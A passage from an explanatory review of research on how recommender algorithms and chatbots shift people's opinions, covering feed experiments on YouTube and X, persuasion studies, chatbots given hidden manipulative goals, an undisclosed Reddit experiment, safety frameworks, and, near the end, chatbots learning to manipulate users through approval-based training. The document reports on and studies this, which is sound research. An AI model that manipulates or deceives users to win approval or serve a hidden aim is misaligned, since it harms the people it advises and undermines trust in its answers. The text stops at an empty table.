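Critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations create filter bubbles, by offering people more of what they already agree with, and lead people down rabbit holes, in which the videos also become steadily more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both claims in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people.

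The researchers built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations for them. In the first three experiments, which had about 2,500 participants each, people watched a starting video and then chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen and two took the opposite side. For others, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total. They answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again straight afterwards, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

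Conservatives who got the slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the changes came mostly from which videos were offered.

Opinions hardly moved, with two exceptions, both in the third experiment. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on the scale, and moderates who had started on a conservative video by 0.05. In the first experiment, the largest effect on conservatives that the data allowed was 0.04, equivalent to about one person in six moving up a single step on every five-point question.

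Moderates' opinions about guns depended on whether the researchers had started them on a liberal or a conservative video, so the scale could detect a change in opinion within 23 minutes. In other experiments, video clips of around a minute have also shifted opinions on immigration and welfare.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people a fixed series of minimum-wage videos, rather than letting them choose. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The researchers again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They also found little sign of rabbit holes in the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, which tended to suggest slightly milder videos after an extreme one.

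These experiments tested whether slanted recommendations change people as a side effect. The researchers set the slant themselves, and no system was rewarded for changing anyone. A fixed three-to-one split can't imitate a recommender that learns how to change each user, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Liu and colleagues also stress that they could not measure the effects of watching for months or years, or on a small number of especially susceptible people. The average would barely change if one viewer in a thousand became an extremist.

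### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, which shows only posts from accounts they follow. This meant a team of economists could run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to stay on one tab. They could also switch the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological tab, which the Meta researchers had not done.

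Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 3,759 had been using the algorithm beforehand and 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Within each of these groups, the researchers could compare people who switched feeds with people who stayed, which let them measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

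Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Among those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is small but considerable for seven weeks of use. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had switched would be more conservative than one who had not about 53 per cent of the time.

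Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of the political measures among the much larger group who had started with it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed follows a few newspapers and some friends. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows her posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she finds them entertaining and follows him. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, it will show her everything that activist posts. Someone who has used the algorithm for years will already follow many such accounts, and will still follow them after switching it off.

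Several of the team's measurements support this. With a browser extension, some participants recorded the first hundred posts that each tab would have shown them:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

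These users still saw more liberal than conservative posts, but the algorithm added more of the conservative ones and replaced much of the news with posts from activists and entertainment accounts. By the end, 11.7 per cent of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in activist accounts they followed consisted entirely of conservative ones. The researchers also looked at what these people's chronological feeds would now contain, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts had risen by 9 percentage points. People who had switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts they followed.

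The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only part of it. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers did not observe whether a new opinion outlasts a return to the chronological feed. The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who chose a chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may differ in other ways that the surveys did not capture, such as how much people like to control what they read.

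This matters for the Meta experiment because the researchers only switched the algorithm off. If Facebook's algorithm had spent years leading people to pages and groups they went on to follow, a chronological feed would have kept showing them those pages and groups, and their opinions might not have changed. The Meta result therefore doesn't rule out a political effect from Facebook's algorithm, though the X result doesn't establish one either. To find out, someone would have to switch Facebook's algorithm on for people who had not been using it.

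The two experiments also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Neither found any effect on affective polarisation, and on X the algorithm did not change which party people identified with. Opinions about a current event, such as a prosecution or a foreign war, are probably easier to shift than loyalties held for decades.

The experiment compared the outputs of two feeds, so it can't show whether anyone at X intended the algorithm to favour conservative posts. The algorithm clearly promoted engagement, since the posts it showed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative activists may have been good at attracting likes, in which case the political shift was a side effect. But Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months by the time of the experiment, and he endorsed Trump a year later, so his preferences might have played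 a part. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter, as X was then called, introduced it in 2016. That makes a side effect somewhat more likely, though it doesn't rule out a later decision to favour conservative posts.

The study also has more ordinary limits. The researchers mostly had to take participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned tab, and about 85 per cent said they did so always or most of the time. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure. X could also have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anybody, as Meta did in 2020.

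### Moving the hostile posts

An experiment published in Science in 2025 came closer to showing which posts matter. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's algorithmic feeds on X as they browsed. Posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party were ranked higher for some people and lower for others. This changed affective polarisation, which neither the Meta experiment nor the switch between X's tabs had done.

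The results may differ because the extension was more narrowly targeted. Swapping one feed for another changes thousands of things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. The extension moved only the posts expected to make people angry at the other side.

In this experiment the researchers decided which posts to move, as a platform's owner could. The result shows that a simple rule about which posts go higher can be enough to change how people feel about their opponents, in either direction, so an owner would not need a system that learns how to manipulate people. The experiment does not show how much hostility X's own ranking adds.

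### Five ways to rank the same posts

On a real platform, the posts, the users and the algorithm all change together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the ranking rule. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen therefore built a miniature social network in which only the rule varied. They ran the experiment in the spring of 2023 and first described it in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024). The Max Planck Institute for Human Development brought it to a wider public in July 2026, after the final version of the paper had appeared, in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*.

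They started by asking about 500 Americans to vote up, vote down or pass on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that would soon prove true or false, such as whether that July would be the hottest on record. People voted up 57 per cent of the posts that fitted their existing beliefs and 24 per cent of those that did not.

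About 1,000 new participants then stated their own beliefs on each topic, as a number from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and stated their beliefs again. One of five rules had selected the posts:

- *Random*: any three posts on the topic.
- *Engagement*: the three with the most votes of any kind, up or down.
- *Personalised engagement*: the three that people of the reader's own political side had voted up most.
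- *Bridging*: the three whose upvotes were most evenly split between liberals and conservatives.
- *Intelligence-based*: posts that the other side had voted up and the reader's own side had tended to pass over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

Personalised engagement is the rule most like those of commercial platforms. Readers gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful, but it also left them with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs.

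The alternatives had mixed results. To compare two rules, the researchers repeatedly drew a group of a hundred people from those who had experienced each rule, and counted how often one group did better than the other. Bridging brought people's opinions closer together than personalised engagement did in 65 per cent of these comparisons, but it did better than the random rule in only 35 per cent. The intelligence-based rule improved the accuracy of the group's average prediction more often than random, bridging or personalised engagement did. But it did better in only 17 per cent of comparisons with plain engagement, which showed everyone the posts with the most votes. Readers rated those posts the least civil and the most emotional, and learned the most from them.

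Plain engagement's success is a reason for caution about the accuracy results, which depended on three predictions. If the most popular posts about the hottest July happened to argue, correctly, that it would break the record, any rule that favoured popular posts would have scored well. With three other predictions, the rules might have ranked differently. The percentages are also less certain than they seem, because each rule had only about 200 readers and the researchers drew all its groups of a hundred from those same 200. Drawing more groups can't show how another 200 readers would have responded.

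The finding about personalised engagement is easier to believe, because the first stage suggests a cause. People vote for what they agree with, so a rule that shows them what their own side has voted for gives them more arguments for what they already think. The rule counts only approval, so if beliefs spread apart or become less accurate, that is a side effect. Nothing in the experiment learned from its readers, so it can't show whether a real recommender would learn that polarised readers vote more and start to exploit that. The experiment also measured beliefs immediately after three posts, and those beliefs may well have drifted back by the next day.

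### The reminder to go to sleep

In most of these experiments, the researchers studied only the people. In 2022, the large Chinese short-video platform described at the start ran an experiment that also tracked what its recommender did next. More than 400 million people use the platform each day, for about 1.8 hours each. Its managers said they wanted people to watch less in the middle of the night. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes what they tried and how it went wrong.

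Twenty-eight celebrities, among them actors, singers and a pianist, recorded videos of under thirty seconds in which they told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these videos a small advantage in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It did this by adding a constant, *b*, to their ranking score:

Score = ordinary score + *b*, if the user is in the treatment group, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m. and the user has not yet been shown a reminder

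The advantage ended for each user after one reminder appeared, so the campaign added at most one extra video to anyone's feed. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75 per cent *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more overall. The campaign raised the share of users who saw a reminder from 2.26 to 18.48 per cent. The rest didn't see one because they were asleep or the video still ranked too low. If the whole increase in late-night use came from the 16 per cent who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their use in those hours rose by about 93 per cent.

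After the platform stopped promoting the videos, late-night use remained between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent higher in the treatment group for the next eight weeks. Overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks.

The researchers' explanation begins with the recommender's lack of evidence about the videos it leaves out. If it wrongly concludes that a man has no interest in celebrities, it stops showing him celebrity videos, and he then has no opportunity to prove it wrong. The error can persist for as long as the feed keeps to its existing policy. The campaign broke into this circle:

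1. The bonus put a celebrity's video in front of the man at two in the morning, when the ordinary ranking would have left it out.
2. He watched it to the end, perhaps because he liked the celebrity, and carried on watching.
3. The platform recorded his response like any other, and the recommender used it to revise its estimate of his tastes.
4. When the bonus ended, the revised estimate remained. The feed now suited him better, so he stayed longer.

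Researchers call it exploration when a system shows people something unexpected in order to learn about them. Here, a campaign with the opposite purpose forced the system to explore. The recommender treated the reminder as a video that a tired person had watched, because it could not treat it as a request to let people sleep.

Three kinds of evidence support this account. First, viewing of live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change at all. People had apparently not just become fonder of the app. Second, people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. behaved the same in both groups, so the bonus had no effect outside those hours. Third, the mix of recommended videos changed, and the change persisted:

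| Kind of video | Share of the control group's recommendations | Change in share, campaign week | Change in share, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes are relative, so games rose from 3.92 per cent of recommendations to about 4.07 per cent. Across 38 categories, the ones that gained most tended to be those the recommender had already shown celebrity fans most often. One would expect this if the recommender had learned that more of its users were like celebrity fans. In nearly every category, people also became more likely to watch what it recommended.

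Even so, the researchers inferred the learning from its results without looking inside the model, and learning may not explain the whole effect. The 14.75 per cent increase comes from the campaign week itself, when the celebrity videos were still appearing, so some of it may be people enjoying a video and staying for the next one. The smaller increase in the following weeks is better evidence of learning.

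The changes in the feed were also tiny. Celebrity videos increased by 0.58 per cent, or one more in every 8,500 recommendations, averaged over the treatment group, and that alone seems unlikely to have kept people up. The researchers think the recommender also became better at choosing *which* game or celebrity video to show, which would not be visible in the category figures. But the feed may have changed only because the ranking takes the time of day into account. People who watch more at night will be shown more of whatever the system usually shows then, even if it has learned nothing new about them. And someone who has stayed up until three for a week may find it hard to go to sleep at eleven the week after, whatever is in the feed.

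The researchers thought habit was a poor explanation, because it would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns and would not rearrange the whole feed. They also expected the recommender to learn most about people it had been showing a moderate number of celebrity videos, since its predictions of their tastes would be less certain. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

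If learning was the main cause, this is the clearest case so far of a feedback loop working against what its operator said it wanted. It is weaker evidence of a system with an end of its own. The company chose both the ranking score, which rewarded viewing, and the reminder, which asked users to go to bed. The lost sleep was a side effect of the two together. Nothing suggests that the recommender acted to defeat the campaign, and it would presumably have made the same use of a cookery video that drew the same response.

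An ordinary trial of the reminder would probably have missed most of this, because companies tend to judge such campaigns by how people respond in the first days, and here the effects lasted two months. The platform could test the explanation directly by running the campaign again and keeping the responses of half the treated users, chosen at random, out of the recommender's training data. If those users went back to their old bedtimes while the others stayed up, the recommender's learning would be the cause. If both halves stayed up equally late, the researchers would have to look for the cause in the users themselves.

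## 2023 to 2026: how well chatbots persuade and what personal data adds

Changing people's feeds for weeks or months moved their political opinions slightly or not at all. A chatbot might change opinions more, because it can answer a person's objections and may have a platform's records about that person. Such a chatbot would make Chollet's control loop easier to run. Researchers have therefore asked how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions, and how much more it changes them when the chatbot has their personal details.

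In all of these experiments, people chose what the chatbot should argue for. The results measure an ability to persuade that a company, a campaign or conceivably the system itself could use, but they are not evidence that any system has ends of its own.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100. They then chatted with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular side, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

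After talking to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people agreed with the position it argued for 11.8 points more than a control group did. The figure was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers also varied factors that might make a model persuasive. A model's first and longest stage of training teaches it to predict text. A later stage, called post-training, shapes how it replies to people.

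| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.59 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
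| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one this model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that can't afford to train a leading model could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

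Most of these gains seem to have come from models making more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. The best combination made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average. At 0.30 points each, those 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. Appealing to people's moral values and sympathetically drawing out their experiences are better-known techniques, but models that used them persuaded people less than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

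The claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent were more accurate than not, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that met this standard fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average combination. The inaccuracies don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce two dozen facts on one subject, such as bus fares, may run out of true ones.

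### What personal details add

Hackenburg and colleagues used personal information in three ways. They put a person's initial rating and written reasons for it into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used it to predict which reply would persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. The average gain was 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation.

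An earlier experiment had suggested that personal details matter far more. Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates gave GPT-4 demographic information about its opponent. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), their first paper on the experiment, reports that people who debated the informed GPT-4 had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

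The published version of 2025 had 900 participants and nearly the same result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that this version put the increase in odds at 81.2 per cent and GPT-4's success rate at 64.4 per cent. Both figures express the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4 per cent. The success rate compares GPT-4 with the human debaters, with 50 per cent meaning that they were equally persuasive, and is not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed.

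Both teams' results can be true, because they made different comparisons. For their headline figure, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 that had personal information with a human, so the figure combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had the information with models that did not. The debates also don't establish that the information made the difference, even though GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had it. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them is small, and an experiment with 900 people measures such a gap much less precisely than one with 76,977.

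The benefit of personalisation also depends on what it is compared with. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out that large studies have found little benefit from tailoring a message compared with using a strong general-purpose prompt. If a model already offers twenty-five facts, some will probably suit the listener without tailoring. People also reveal a good deal about themselves as they argue, so a chatbot that starts with no profile may soon have a rough one.

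*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. In both, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

None of these experiments gave a chatbot anything like a platform's record of a person. They supplied details such as nine facts and a paragraph of reasons, whereas a platform may hold several years of searches, purchases and late-night conversations. A long record might reveal which worries or friendships matter most to someone, and a persuader could use those in ways it couldn't use age or party. The evidence makes large gains from ordinary personal details unlikely, but we can infer much less from it about a full record.

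### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalisation on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On the Reddit forum Change My View, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over several months ending in March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

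The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They reported that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

In a draft summary, the researchers claimed that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Personalised comments did barely better than generic ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues' work would suggest. The comparison with humans is harder to interpret because many people comment on the forum to joke or let off steam, whereas every one of the researchers' comments was meant to persuade. Their comments could also include life stories invented to suit the argument, an advantage over honest human commenters.

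The moderators complained to the university that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher. The researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists cannot check the figures, which come from one of the few tests of AI persuasion on people who were not paid to take part.

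### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against people, including skilled persuaders, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They matched participants with either a person or a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without telling them which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, professional fundraisers who canvass for charities, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

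The survey workers moved people 4.7 points, the canvassers 6.9 and the debaters 8.3. In the experiments with debaters, the AI models averaged 13.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually had an estimated effect above the AI average.

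The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the quantity of information rather than special insight into the other person, which is somewhat reassuring about personal data. But people could hardly tell when the information was false. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

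Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues, usually about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

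An effect of 1.9 points ten months after a single conversation is still surprising. People who use a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, add to it or bore them.

### From opinions to actions

Recruitment requires people to act, and a change in someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. In the first of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points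 compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points.

Across fifteen combinations of model and prompt, those that changed opinions more did not tend to get more people to sign (the correlation was 0.05). Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

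The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. This suggests that a system that needed helpers might gain little from using personal data to tailor its words to each person, but a good deal from using it to choose whom to approach. A platform's records are well suited to finding sympathisers. The experiments on personalisation could not measure this advantage, because they assigned people at random and varied only what the chatbot knew about them.

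The last of the 2026 experiments on skilled persuaders had a similar result with money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. When the researchers offered people a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

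Signing a petition or giving away a pound one has just received takes little commitment. The researchers also paid people to sit through the conversation, and most would probably leave outside an experiment. Facebook's 2010 voting notice had a far smaller effect on each person, but it reached millions who had opened the site for other reasons. Chatbots might also achieve wide reach, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week. Political campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters.

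### Chatbots with hidden aims

In the experiments described so far, the persuader usually argued openly for its side. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that claimed to be helping. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

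A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the person came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative version. With the neutral chatbot, they switched in 28.3 per cent of cases according to the paper's results section and 35.8 per cent according to its abstract, both well below the manipulative rate. In the emotional decisions, people switched in about 42 per cent of cases with the manipulative versions and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. Giving the model a hidden aim was enough to raise the rate, and adding the list of techniques made no difference to how often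 people switched.

All three versions had the participant's answers to a personality test, so the experiment can't show what that information added. Each group had only about forty people, who chose among fictional, unbranded products with little to go on except a short description and the chatbot's advice. Someone spending their own money could read reviews or ask a friend. Even so, more than three quarters of people in the manipulative groups called the chatbot helpful.

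*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports a much larger test, with some real money at stake, of 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others read information cards slanted the same way. This is a harder comparison for the chatbot than a neutral chat, because the cards were also written to persuade.

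The chatbot did best on investments, where it changed more people's choices than the cards did and got more of them to stake a bonus on those choices. On public policy, it got more people than the cards did to agree to sign a petition, but no more to give money. On supplements, it was no better than the cards at getting people to pay for a trial. Participants found it repetitive on that subject, possibly because of Gemini's safety training on health. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a model that seems harmless in one test could be effective elsewhere.

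The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, in half of the chatbot conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies used such tactics when it was told to, and 8.8 per cent did when it was told not to deceive. However, the additional tactics seldom made Gemini more persuasive, and people who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded. A regulatory ban on these tactics would therefore make chatbots more honest but might not make them much less persuasive.

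### What companies do with the conversations

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help select the posts and adverts they see. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT also store memories of their users to tailor their answers. This is useful for most purposes. For example, a vegetarian doesn't have to mention their diet every time they ask for a recipe.

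Chatbot persuasion is more worrying when a third party pays for the answer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, write that major AI companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content, which some had called a "last resort". To test its effect, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

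| How people chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to take them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to sell. The label, the usual legal remedy for hidden advertising, had no statistically clear effect. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but only 14.6 per cent of people in that group thought the chatbot had favoured anything. The stakes were low, since a sponsored novel may be as good as any other. Most people who had chosen to keep their book rather than take a dollar in cash still kept it after the researchers revealed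 the trick.

In an arrangement like this, the goal is the advertiser's and the company's. A company could also influence political opinion, because it can decide which views its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies would keep this power even if everyone had equal access to the same chatbots.

Companies can also use conversations to train more persuasive models, which depends much less on what they know about any one person. The method that made the small Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o required tens of thousands of conversations and a measure of how each had turned out. A platform has far more conversations, and if it also sells things, it can see which ones ended in a purchase. The UK's AI Security Institute, which funded much of this research, does not share the transcripts of the 2026 experiments with outsiders, partly because people could use them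 to train persuasive models. Centralised data may therefore be most valuable to a persuader for showing which replies work on people in general. The training method's gain was modest for models that companies had already trained extensively, but those tests used far less data than a large platform has.

### Where developers set the threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which, without precautions, a model could contribute to severe harm. The new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation alongside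 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as exploratory.

The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level and tests whether its models reach it. If one does, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If a model reaches the critical level, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company.

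OpenAI had moved the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its framework and left the problem mainly to its rules on how people may use its products.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It deals separately with models that might pursue aims their developers did not intend, and sets levels for their stealth, awareness of their own situation and skill at AI research. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only when a model is released outside the company. The manipulation rules would therefore not cover a model that manipulated Google's staff for reasons of its own, though the other rules might apply.

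The tests make the same assumption. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) notes that earlier research on persuasion by language models mostly relied on explicit instructions to persuade, which people rarely give in everyday use. Even in the gentler half of its experiment, DeepMind gave Gemini the goal and left it to choose only the tactics. Such tests would miss a chatbot that had learned from people's feedback to manipulate them without anyone asking it to.

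## 2024 to 2026: chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot could learn to manipulate people without being told to if its training rewards it for their approval. Companies have ordinary reasons to train on approval. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for free, whereas professional annotators have to be paid, and a thumbs-down often means something went wrong.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to leave his job and open a café. With invented numbers, the training might go like this:

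1. The chatbot picks its words partly at random, so its replies to such questions vary. Some dwell on rents and failure rates, others on how brave the plan is.
2. Users give the sober replies a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time and the encouraging ones 30 per cent.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that users approved of, so it encourages people more often.
4. Some encouraging replies leave people happier than before, or surer that they are right, and people in that state press thumbs-up more readily. The next round of training favours those replies in particular.

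In the first three steps, the chatbot only tells people what they already like to hear. In the fourth, it also gets better ratings by changing them. A recommender had an incentive to change its users mainly if its score covered their later clicks, but a chatbot's reply can change someone's mood or beliefs before that person rates it, so even a system optimized only for short-term reward can have this incentive.

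### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback would lead it to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that works with examples individually labeled good or bad, such as replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, picked those the simulated users had rated highest and lowest, and trained the next version on them.

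| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
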